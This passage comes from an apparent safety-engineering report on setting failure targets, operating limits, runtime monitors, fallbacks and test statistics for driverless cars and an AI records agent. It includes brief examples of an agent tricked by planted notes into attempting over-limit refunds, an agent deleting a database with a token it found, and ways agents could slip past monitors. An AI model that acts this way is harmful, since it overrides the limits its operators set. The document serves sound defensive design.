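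For a much simpler calculation than RAND's, suppose driverless cars could take over a tenth of American driving, a share that now causes about 4,000 deaths a year. Cars that were 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, or 4,000 over a decade. A regulator who waited that decade for cars that were 90% safer would lose those 4,000 lives. The wait would gain nothing if the better cars would have arrived on the same date anyway, and it would delay them if developers learn from driving on public roads.

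The calculation assumes that the early cars really are 10% safer. If they are 10% more dangerous, the same decision causes 4,000 deaths instead of preventing 4,000, and nobody can tell from fatality data at the start which case is true. It also assumes that early crashes do not delay the technology. Cars that are 90% safer would save 3,600 lives a year, so if a public backlash postponed them by more than about 13 months, early approval would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Koopman and Widen think a loss of trust is likely if companies rely too heavily on net statistics.

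The calculation also treats lives as interchangeable. The people who die in early crashes are different from those later, better cars would save, and they may not have agreed to the risk. Koopman and Widen describe this as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones.

The delay argument is a good reason not to demand near-perfection, but it does little to support approving a vehicle whose small advantage might be a statistical error. Koopman agrees that near-perfection should not be required. He sees no reason to hold a vehicle back for further improvement once it has met all his conditions.

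### Comparing an agent with a clerk

Koopman and Widen suggest that their criteria could be a template for other safety-critical automation. The records agent is a useful test of this suggestion because there is no equivalent of national crash statistics for its work, and the choice of human baseline is less obvious than it is for driving.

An agent that will replace both a clerk and the colleague who checks the clerk's work should be compared with the two of them together. Suppose the clerk gets 1 change in 1,000 wrong and the colleague catches three-quarters of these mistakes, so 1 change in 4,000 ends up wrong. An agent that gets 1 in 2,000 wrong makes half as many errors as the clerk alone, but twice as many as get past the clerk and colleague together.

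The company also has to find out how often its clerks make mistakes. Clerks often correct their own errors without recording them, so the company may have to recheck a sample of old records. If they make 1 error in 1,000 changes, a sample of 5,000 would contain about five errors, but could easily contain two or nine. The human baseline may therefore be as uncertain as the agent's error rate.

People and agents also make different kinds of mistakes. The agent described earlier, which garbles 1 record in 10,000 and very rarely wipes a whole table, makes mistakes with an expected cost of 5.5p per change. Suppose a clerk garbles 1 record in 1,000, at £50 each, but has no permission to delete tables. The clerk's mistakes have an expected cost of 5p per change. In a trial of 10,000 changes, the clerk would make about 10 mistakes and the agent about one, so the agent would look ten times safer even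 though its expected cost is slightly higher.

There may be no human rate to compare with for deleting tables. The company could set a fixed limit for that action, or apply ALARP and require someone to approve each deletion. ALARP is probably better, because approving such a rare action takes very little effort.

An error rate that is tolerable for a person may not be tolerable for a machine that works much faster. A clerk who makes 200 changes a day and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong makes a mistake about once a week. An agent that makes 50 changes a minute around the clock makes 72,000 a day, and at the same error rate 72 of them would be wrong. If each mistake takes an hour to repair, the company would need nine people to keep up.

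If the company has only 200 changes to make each day, however, the agent finishes in four minutes and makes no more mistakes than the clerk did. But it works too fast for anyone to notice a problem after the first few changes and stop it. The company should therefore compare errors per change to judge the quality of the work, and errors per day to judge whether it can handle the mistakes.

### Whether the target should tighten as oversight falls

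In the pressure-vessel example, removing the operator made the requirement on the automatic function ten times stricter, but the tolerable accident frequency stayed the same. The UN rules similarly apply one human benchmark to both Level 3 cars, in which a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4 and 5 cars, which may have nobody to take over.

The same approach works for the agent. Suppose the company tolerates 10 uncorrected harmful changes a year. If a clerk catches three in four, the agent can make up to 40 harmful changes a year without exceeding that limit, compared with only 10 if there is no clerk.

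This holds if the target limits harm, but a target that limits the number of failures has to tighten further, because each failure does more damage when nobody is there to stop it. In the earlier example of records corrupted overnight, the failure did 60 times more damage.

Some people would tighten the limit on harm as well. Koopman and Widen cite a survey by Liu and colleagues in which people found self-driving cars tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but broadly acceptable only if they were about a hundred times as safe. Public distrust is a practical reason for a stricter limit. But a cyclist's injuries are no worse because a machine was driving, and a limit that is too strict would delay vehicles that could prevent such injuries.

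Uncertainty is a better reason for extra strictness. A company that removes its clerk also loses the clerk's protection against errors in its estimates. If the agent's true failure rate could be three times the estimate, the company should aim for about three harmful changes a year to stay below 10. It could relax that margin as evidence accumulates while keeping the limit at 10.

Under ALARP, unlike the other targets, the company also has to consider whether it should remove the clerk at all. If the clerk costs £40,000 a year and prevents £100,000 of losses, keeping the clerk is reasonably practicable, even if the agent would meet its target without the clerk.

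## Operating limits, monitors and fallback

As well as limiting harm, for example in deaths per mile, the requirements have to specify the conditions in which the system may operate, how it recognises that it is leaving them, and what it does then. For a driverless taxi, this includes what to do when rain turns to snow.

### Where a vehicle may drive

A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself. A driverless taxi's ODD might cover the mapped streets of one city at up to 40 miles an hour, by day or night, in dry weather or moderate rain but not snow. The developer's safety evidence applies only in those conditions.

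An operating condition can seem precise but omit an important detail. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot whose operating domain includes "walls". The robot's laser sensor may not detect a translucent wall, so the specification has to state what the walls are made of. A shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for adults and children. However, too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable. Ten features with four possible values each give more than a million combinations.

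The conditions also have to be safe in combination. In one of the guidance's illustrations, a vehicle may drive through fog by day if visibility is at least 10 metres and its speed is below 60 miles an hour. Each limit is easy to check, but a taxi that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs about 57 metres to stop from 60 miles an hour on a dry road. To stop within 10 metres, it would have to stay below about 23 miles an hour. A better specification would make the speed limit depend on visibility.

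### What an agent may do

An AI agent's limits are mainly limits on its authority: the actions, tools and resources it may use without asking. In R-BED, Srivastava proposes sorting an agent's actions into four reversibility classes:

- **R0:** no external effect
- **R1:** automatically reversible
- **R2:** reversible only with effort or compensation
- **R3:** irreversible

The company then chooses the class from which a person has to approve each action. For the records agent, a specification might look like this (the figures are invented):

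| Action | Class | Limit | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read supplier and invoice records | R0 | Those two tables only | None |
| Correct a supplier's address | R1 | 200 a day; the database keeps old versions for 30 days | None |
| Pay an invoice | R2 | £1,000 each and £5,000 a day without approval | A clerk, above either limit |
| Merge two supplier records | R2 | 10 a day | A clerk |
| Change a supplier's bank details | R3 | 5 a day | A clerk, after phoning the supplier |
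| Permanently delete a record | R3 | One at a time, never a whole table | Two people |
| Send records outside the company | R3 | Forbidden | Not available |

Three further limits apply to everything the agent does:

- **Tools:** the agent may use the database interface and the payment queue, but has no command line, web browser or e-mail.
- **Delegation:** it may pass work to a sub-agent, but the sub-agent may not pass it on. Under Srivastava's rule, a sub-agent never holds authority that the agent itself lacks.
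- **Memory:** it erases its notes after each task, so that a clerk's approval on Monday cannot become a standing permission on Tuesday.

This company requires approval at R2 and above. It exempts small payments because a clerk who had to approve every £40 invoice would probably stop reading them.

Changing a supplier's bank details is in R3 even though anyone could change them back in seconds. A payment run could send money to the wrong account before then, and the company may never recover it. An action's class therefore has to reflect what other systems could do with the change before anyone looks at it.

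Caps limit the loss however unreliable the agent is. If nobody checks the payments over a four-day holiday weekend, the agent can misdirect at most £20,000 without approval. The company can rely on that figure without estimating how often the agent fails. But the agent and its sub-agents have to share a single cap. If 10 sub-agents each had a daily cap of £5,000, they could pay out £50,000 a day between them without any one exceeding the agent's own limit.

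Srivastava requires a mechanism outside the model to enforce each limit, whatever the model produces, so an instruction to the agent not to make large payments doesn't count as a limit. In an invented example, a customer-service agent reads notes that tell it to issue refunds above its limit, and it tries to in 3 of 20 trials. The company then adds an independent check on its own server. The agent still requests such refunds, but none of 60 forced attempts goes through. Even if these results were real, the true success rate could be as high as 6%.

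The company also has to consider every password and access token the agent can reach. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it found on the user's machine.

Any check has to come before the action takes effect. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating business agents, points out that a log can show what happened without showing that a limit held. For example, an agent might prepare a $75,000 payment, but the payment system would not send it until the required person had approved it. The check can also narrow a request, for instance by letting the records agent correct only 200 of the 5,000 addresses it asked to correct.

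### Recognising the edge

A taxi can stay within its ODD only if it can detect when it is leaving, but it often has no sensor for the relevant condition. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that may not drive in very heavy rain but has no direct measure of rainfall intensity to check against this limit, so it uses its automatic wipers' switch to their fastest setting as a warning. This works because the wipers switch before the rain reaches the limit.

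Sensor readings are also late and inexact, so the system needs a margin. A drone that can fly safely in steady winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour, with gusts of up to 20, might treat 12 as its limit. The margin makes the drone safer but keeps it on the ground on some days when it could have flown safely.

When conditions hover around a limit, the system may repeatedly stop and resume in quick succession. Developers can prevent this by making the conditions for resuming stricter than those for stopping. For example, a driverless taxi might stop taking passengers as soon as the rain becomes too heavy, but start again only after 10 minutes of lighter rain.

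Excessive caution can also be dangerous if a person has to take over. Hawkins and colleagues imagine a ship that steers itself only in wide channels. It may run aground if it keeps control when the channel narrows, but if it gives up control in a wide channel, the crew may not be ready to steer. Developers therefore have to test for both false and missed alarms at the boundary.

The records agent needs stated operating conditions as well as authority limits. Suppose the company buys a rival whose invoice dates put the day first. The agent's permissions have not changed, but nobody has tested it on these records. A simple program could count how many incoming records fail a format check and pause the agent when the number jumps. The check would miss a date such as 04/03, which is valid in either order.

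### A simple monitor for a complex controller

A developer may be unable to prove that a neural network will always keep a drone inside its permitted airspace. It is much easier to prove this about a small program that does nothing else. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, takes advantage of this difference. It pairs a complex controller with a runtime monitor, a simpler component that checks the system while it runs, and a simple backup controller. They work together in a loop:

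1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor works out where the action could leave the system by the time of the next check.
3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from there, the monitor lets the action through.
4. Otherwise the backup takes over.

Bloomfield and Rushby note that F3269, a standard practice for unmanned aircraft from the standards body ASTM International, endorses this approach.

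For a drone approaching the edge of its airspace, the monitor has to act while there is still room to stop:

distance at which to intervene = speed × time between checks + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + position error

Suppose the drone flies at up to 10 metres a second, can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared in the strongest permitted wind, and knows its position to within 3 metres. If the monitor checks twice a second, the drone could travel 5 metres before the next check and another 20 while braking. The backup must therefore take control whenever a check shows the drone within 28 metres of the edge. The calculation does not depend on how the complex controller works, so the developer can retrain the controller without redoing the proof, as long as the drone's top speed and braking stay the same.

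### What a proof about the monitor covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a program meets its specification in every case its assumptions allow. Tests could only sample the drone's possible flights, but a proof would cover every flight its assumptions allow. It would show that if the backup can keep the drone inside its airspace at one check, it can still do so at the next. If the backup can also do so at take-off, it can do so for the whole flight.

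The proof doesn't show that its assumptions are true. If the navigation system is wrong by 10 metres instead of 3, the drone could end up 7 metres outside its airspace even though the proof contains no mistake. The rule itself may also be wrong. If someone draws the boundary around the wrong field, a monitor that works correctly will still keep the drone over that field.

An aircraft's monitor can get the aircraft's position from a conventional navigation system that uses no machine learning. A self-driving taxi's monitor also has to know where pedestrians are, and that information usually comes from a learned perception system. If the monitor relies on the same perception system as the main controller, it will miss any pedestrians the controller misses. Bloomfield and Rushby write that such a monitor "may be verified but it is not assurable".

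A monitor can fail when the predictions it relies on are wrong, as the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona illustrates. The car's sensors detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, so it never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfectly verified monitor that relied on those predictions would not have braked in time.

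One remedy is to give the monitor its own simple sensors and a conventional program that brakes for any large object ahead. Such a monitor is easier to verify but cruder. The main system might recognise an empty cardboard box and drive over it, whereas the monitor would brake hard and risk being hit from behind. It would also offer little protection against a car approaching from the side.

Another remedy is to build a second learned perception system that differs from the first. If each misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and they fail independently, both miss only 1 in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against relying on that figure, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. They suggest combining the two remedies, much as in nuclear plants, where a limitation system acts before the plant reaches the point of emergency shutdown, so the shutdown system is rarely needed. In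 a car, the second perception system could likewise make sudden braking rare, while the simple monitor remained as the last defence.

### Monitoring a language-model agent

A monitor for the records agent can enforce any rule that depends only on facts the monitor can read directly, such as the tool, the amount, the number of records, the recipient, the rate of changes and the age of the latest backup. A developer could prove, for example, that no payment above £1,000 leaves the queue without a clerk's approval. The proof would not cover a payment made through the bank's website with a saved password, so the company also has to block every other way of making a payment.

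A simple monitor cannot determine whether an invoice is genuine or whether two suppliers with the same name are the same firm. It can still limit the damage from a wrong answer by capping payments and keeping old versions of merged records.

Some rules depend on what the agent did earlier. In Hossain and colleagues' example, sending the auditor a file was unsafe only because the agent had earlier put raw invoice rows in it. A monitor could label the rows as internal, apply the same label to any file made from them, and block labelled files from leaving the company. But an agent can read the rows and retype them. To catch this, the monitor would have to label everything the agent writes after reading them, including the totals that the auditor is supposed to receive. A clerk or a separate program would then have to release the totals.

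A second language model can judge such cases more flexibly, but nobody can verify it the way they can verify a small program. Anthropic's automated check did far better than its human testers, but it still let through 11% of the planted dangerous commands. The same misleading text might also fool both models. Such a check is a useful addition to fixed limits, but a poor substitute for them where an action could destroy something permanently.

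If an agent makes 72,000 changes a day, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 will raise about seven false alarms daily. The monitor should therefore usually hold only the flagged change and let the agent carry on with other work. Holding a change is a good fallback for most office tasks because the update can wait. It is less safe shortly before a deadline, such as payroll, when delay also causes harm.

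### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A system needs a safe state to move to when part of it breaks. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between two designs. A fail-safe system detects a fault and moves to a safe state, which may mean switching off. A fail-operational system keeps performing its essential functions after the first fault.

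Whether a system can safely switch off after a failure can depend on whether a person is ready to take over. If the power steering motor fails in an ordinary car, the system can reduce its help gradually, warn the driver and switch off, because the driver can still turn the wheel by hand. If the same motor carries out the commands of an automated driving system and nobody is ready to steer, switching it off leaves the car without steering.

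This was a key finding of the study, a companion to the one that gave several lane-centring hazards a higher grade when the driver's attention lapsed. Engineers often treat an immediate return to manual control as a safe state, but it may stop being one as automation increases:

| Level of automation | Possible response to a fault |
|---|---|
| Level 1, or Level 2 with an engaged driver | Hand back control immediately |
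| Level 2 with a disengaged driver, or Level 3 | Hand back control after enough warning |
| Levels 4 and 5 | Keep operating in a reduced mode, pull over or stop |

A Level 3 system may not be able to warn the driver early enough. Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers have taken around 35 seconds to steer steadily after retaking control. Brewer and colleagues note that aviation uses warnings of roughly 20 seconds, and that current lane-centring systems may not be able to give even that much. A car that can't give enough warning has to keep driving itself until it reaches safety.

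Fail-operational designs usually need duplicate parts. For example, three computers can each calculate a car's steering command, so that two can outvote one that disagrees. The car can also use different equipment for the same job, such as braking the wheels on one side to turn when the steering motor fails. In either case, the redundant parts need separate power supplies.

After the first fault the taxi has less protection, so it should not keep driving for long. Suppose each of its two steering computers fails on average once in 10,000 hours. If one fails and the taxi pulls over within 30 seconds, the chance that the other fails in that time is about 1 in 1.2 million. If the taxi instead drives for another eight hours, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,250.

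### The minimal risk condition

A fallback aims for a stable state called a minimal risk condition. For a driverless taxi, this is usually a stop out of traffic. If the taxi can't steer, it may have to stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. Brewer and colleagues accept that such a stop would otherwise count as unsafe but may be better than continuing with a serious fault.

The new UN rules on automated driving use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate because a stopped car can still be in danger. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, would require the vehicle to fall back to this condition whenever there is too little time to hand control to the user.

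Reaching the condition does not prove that the fallback was safe. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft rules from April, pointed out that companies would have to report a failure to reach the condition but not a stop in an unsafe place. That part of the rules also would not require them to report conflicts with other road users on the way there. A regulator who counted only the failures could conclude that a fleet's fallback worked well even if its taxis were blocking junctions.

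For other machines, the right response depends on where they are. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a submersible that can rise if it has gone too deep. A drone blown out to sea can't treat landing as its safe state. Spacecraft have a "safe mode" in which they turn their solar panels to the sun, point an antenna at Earth and wait for commands.

Many driverless taxis can also get help from a person. In remote assistance, someone at a control centre answers a question or suggests a route while the taxi keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers. Remote assistance is useful when the taxi can wait safely for an answer, but it is too slow to protect a cyclist who swerves in front of the taxi a second before impact.

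### The pedestrian under the Cruise taxi

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver.

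The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the taxi's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The fallback therefore followed its programmed response to a side impact, which was to move out of traffic. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay still after a collision like this one.

The case shows the weakness of a fallback that relies on the same perception as the system it is supposed to protect. More tests might not have revealed the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of tests would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels.

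A simpler rule would have helped: after hitting a person or an unidentified object, the taxi should stay still until someone confirms that it is safe to move. A stopped car can cause another crash, so suppose staying put carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a second crash as harmful as dragging someone. The taxi should then move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. Software that has misread the collision can't establish that.

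### The power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Many Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said its taxis treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit lights that day. But they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and a surge in these requests caused delays.

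The invented fleet of 1,000 taxis shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each taxi normally asks for help once every two hours and each request takes a minute to answer. About eight people would be busy at any time, so a staff of 12 would normally be enough. If a power cut makes each taxi ask for help after every 5 minutes of driving, the 12 staff could still answer only 12 taxis a minute, and each taxi would wait about 78 minutes for every 5 minutes of driving.

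Hiring enough people for the worst day would be expensive, and the same emergency might cut their connection to the taxis. The requirement should therefore state what a taxi does if it gets no answer. It could wait before the junction instead of in it, and after a fixed time take another route or park. Waymo said it would give its taxis information about power cuts so that they could cross unlit junctions more decisively. This reduces requests for help, but it relies more on the taxi's own decisions at a junction where human drivers may be confused too.

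### The database change that stopped halfway

Stopping a software agent is not always safe either. Suppose the records agent is moving 10,000 supplier records to a new table and deletes each old record once it has copied it. A monitor halts it, as intended, after 6,000. The payment program still reads the old table, so it finds only 4,000 suppliers, and the company can't pay the other 6,000.

Databases have a standard protection against this, the transaction, which groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent stops halfway, the database restores the original records. However, a long transaction may lock the table and prevent staff from using it, so the database also needs to cancel any transaction that exceeds a time limit.

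A transaction in one database can't recall a payment or an e-mail, and usually can't undo a change in another company's system. For those, the developer has to arrange the work so that it is safe to stop after every step. The agent could move the suppliers like this:

1. Copy all 10,000 records and leave the originals alone.
2. Have a separate program compare the two tables.
3. Switch the payment program to the new table in one step.
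4. Keep the old table for 30 days, then ask two people to approve its deletion.

If the agent stops before the switch, the payment program keeps using the old table, and if it stops afterwards, the new table is already complete. Staff may edit the old records during the copying, so the company also has to block those edits or copy them to the new table before the switch.

The software that restores the records should be separate from the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may also misunderstand the repair. The agent should not be able to delete the old table or the backup that the repair depends on.

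### Rules for machinery and ships

The EU Machinery Regulation sets requirements for remote supervision of autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless tractors and warehouse vehicles, but does not cover driverless taxis. Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may use this function only to stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, and only when they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. As of December 2026, the regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027.

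An autonomous tractor in an empty field can sensibly stop when supervision fails. A driverless taxi that stopped wherever it lost its mobile signal might block a tunnel, so it needs to be able to reach a safer place on its own.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has written a code for autonomous ships. It scheduled adoption of a voluntary version for May 2026 and planned for a mandatory code to take effect on 1 January 2032. The code's "operational envelope" is similar to an ODD, and its "fallback state" is what a ship enters when it can't stay within that envelope. A ship may need several fallback states, because it can anchor in shallow water but not in the deep ocean, and it may drift onto rocks if it shuts down its engines in a storm.

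## What testing can show before deployment

Operating limits, monitors and a fallback make a driverless taxi safer, but a regulator still needs to know how often it will fail. Testers can estimate this by running the system many times before deployment and counting the failures, but when failures are rare, this takes far more trials than most people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. We want n to be large enough that a system this bad would pass only 5% of the time:

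(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. A developer therefore needs about 3/p trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p.

| Claim | Failure-free evidence needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| A clerk misses fewer than 1 in 10 harmful changes | 29 planted errors |
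| An agent makes an irreversible error less than once in 100,000 actions | 300,000 actions |
| A driverless car causes deaths at a lower rate than US drivers | 275 million miles |
| An aircraft function fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

The figure for cars comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, they used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and assumed that nobody died during the test. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance. If one person died during the test, supporting the same claim would take 435 million miles.

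A small improvement on human driving takes even longer to show. Over 10 billion miles, US drivers would cause about 109 deaths, and cars that were 20% safer would cause about 87. Such totals vary by about 10 by chance, so the difference would barely be distinguishable from chance.

Being "95% confident" means that a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. Safer cars can also fail. A car that causes deaths at half the human rate has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one at a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. A car therefore has to be much safer than human drivers to be likely to pass.

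### What the rule assumes

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testers must sample conditions at random, in the proportions the system will meet in real use. Suppose an autonomous taxi is never tested in heavy rain, which makes up 1% of its real miles and makes a crash 100 times more likely. The true crash rate is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 times the rate in the test, so the test misses about half the risk. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that a result from one environment does not predict reliability in another, because nobody knows how to compare the stress that each puts on a program.

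The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the records agent completes 3,000 tasks of 100 actions each, 300,000 actions in all, without an irreversible error. If its errors come mostly from misunderstanding a task at the start, the company has effectively run only 3,000 independent trials, which support a claim that fewer than one task in 1,000 will include such an error.

Someone must also judge each result correctly. At 50 changes a minute, the agent makes 300,000 changes in 100 hours. A clerk who spent a minute checking each one would need 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Any kind of error the clerk cannot recognise will never appear in the count, however long the test runs.

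### When an update undoes the evidence

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, but developers of driverless cars change their software often. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had wrongly determined that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and should move.

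Waymo's software already had a feature for getting out of the way of such vehicles. The fault appeared only when the 20 August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The NTSB is still investigating incidents with school buses in Austin, Texas, including two that happened in January 2026, after the fix.

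Miles driven before August could not have revealed this fault, because the fault did not yet exist. Littlewood and Strigini likewise warn that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. The only way they see to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble.

On the strictest view, every software update resets the mile count to zero. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take about two years, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software several times by then.

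Discarding all earlier test evidence after an update seems too strict, since much of the software stays the same and developers can repeat old tests on each release. But they can keep the old evidence only where they can show that the update changed nothing relevant, which is hard with a neural network because retraining it to recognise one kind of object can change how it responds to others.

### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

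NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made the classic case against relying on tests for software that lives depend on in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program that must fail on no more than one 10-hour flight in a billion. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

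Butler and Finelli then examined ways around the problem, such as fixing each bug as it appears and predicting the program's reliability from the trend. In an experiment they cite, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

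Testing tends to find the most troublesome faults first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them helps less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, testing for about 12 times as long raised the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

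Redundancy does not avoid the problem either, because no feasible test can show that two programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If a misunderstanding shared by their programmers makes them fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, and testers who assumed independence would overestimate the pair's reliability a thousandfold. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict.

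Butler and Finelli argue that this forces engineers either to set requirements modest enough to test or to give up on measuring reliability by experiment. The industrial standard IEC 61508 reflects the same difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

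Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, disagree with people who have used these arguments to defend certifying software without any estimate of its failure rate. They also say they set no fixed limit on what anyone can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Butler and Finelli's figures support this. A program that takes 10 inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their target, but one that acts once a day would need only 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second.

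Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the main doubt then shifts from the number of tests to whether the test equipment reproduces real conditions and evaluates the results correctly.

### Starting from what is already known

The rule of three uses only the test result, not anything else the developer knows about the system. With Bayesian statistics, the developer can also use earlier evidence, such as design reviews and component tests, to form a prior belief and then update it as test results come in. But an optimistic developer could start with so much confidence that hardly any testing would seem necessary.

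Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this danger. Assessors state only the prior belief they can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose they have some confidence that a taxi causes deaths at no more than a tenth of the human rate p, and claim nothing more. In the worst case, a taxi that meets this description only just meets it, and one that does not is only slightly more dangerous than human drivers, which makes it hardest for a test to expose. After n miles without a death:

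odds that the taxi is safer than human drivers = prior odds × e^(0.9pn)

Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1. To move from one to the other, the taxi needs about 76 million miles without a death, using Kalra and Paddock's death rate:

| Prior confidence that the taxi is at least ten times safer | Miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is safer than human drivers |
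|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Strong prior evidence reduces the driving required by nearly three-quarters, but weak prior evidence doesn't reduce it at all. If the initial odds that the taxi is safer are even, it needs more miles than under the rule of three, because this calculation must also establish how likely the taxi is to be safer.

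Bloomfield and Rushby show that, with no other information, a system that has run for n hours without failing has only about a 50% chance of running for another n. If engineers were already 95% confident that the system had no faults, it would probably run for another 10n hours, but almost all of that assurance comes from their earlier confidence. Even under the worst assumption about how often a faulty system would fail, the chance of a failure in those 10n hours would be about 4% after the test, compared with at most 5% without any test.

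The method's results are therefore only as reliable as the reasons for the prior belief. Engineers can justify high confidence in conventional software by examining its design closely, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible at present for learned components. So a strong prior is easier to defend for a simple runtime monitor than for the neural network it checks.

### Testing the dangerous moments

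Most test miles reveal little, because nothing dangerous happens in them. A scenario catalogue lists dangerous situations so that testers can create each one on a track or in simulation. Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of a driverless taxi once every 100,000 miles, and the regulator will accept one serious crash from such swerves in 100 million miles. To meet that limit, the taxi must crash in no more than 1 in 1,000 swerves. Three thousand staged swerves without a crash would support the claim that it does. Encountering that many swerves on the road would take about 300 million miles.

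This result applies to a city only if the staged swerves resemble real ones and the estimate of how often cyclists swerve is right for that city. If cyclists there swerve five times as often as estimated, the risk is five times as high.

The catalogue also has to include the dangerous situations that matter. If a fleet drives 3 million miles without meeting a dangerous situation missing from it, the developer can be 95% confident that such situations arise less than once in a million miles. But if one in ten of them were fatal, they could still cause a death every 10 million miles, about nine times the US rate. Testing for dangers nobody has thought of therefore still takes a very large number of miles.

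Catalogues built from human crashes leave out crashes peculiar to driverless cars, like the one in which the Cruise taxi tried to pull over with a pedestrian underneath. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is good evidence about mistakes that people make, but it provides little evidence about crashes like the Cruise one.

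### Making rare dangers common in simulation

A simulation can also save time by making dangerous situations much more frequent than they are in real life, then correcting for the difference. Suppose 1 swerve in 1,000 is very sharp, and nearly all the crashes happen in those. The developer could proceed as follows:

1. Estimate from road data how often sharp swerves happen.
2. Make half of all simulated swerves sharp.
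3. Count each crash in a sharp swerve as 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002 of a crash.
4. Divide the corrected total by the number of simulated swerves.

If 10,000 simulated swerves produced 50 crashes, all in sharp swerves, the estimated risk would be 50 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000, or 1 crash in 100,000 swerves. With the natural mix of swerves, the developer would need about 5 million to see 50 crashes. The method is 500 times faster in this invented case, but the speedup depends on how rare the danger is and how well the developer has guessed where it occurs.

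A wrong guess can cause a large error. The simulation made ordinary swerves half as common as they really are, so a crash in one would count as about two crashes, and a single such crash would raise the estimate about twentyfold. If ordinary swerves do cause rare crashes but none appears in the 10,000 runs, the developer will badly underestimate the risk.

### Checking the simulator

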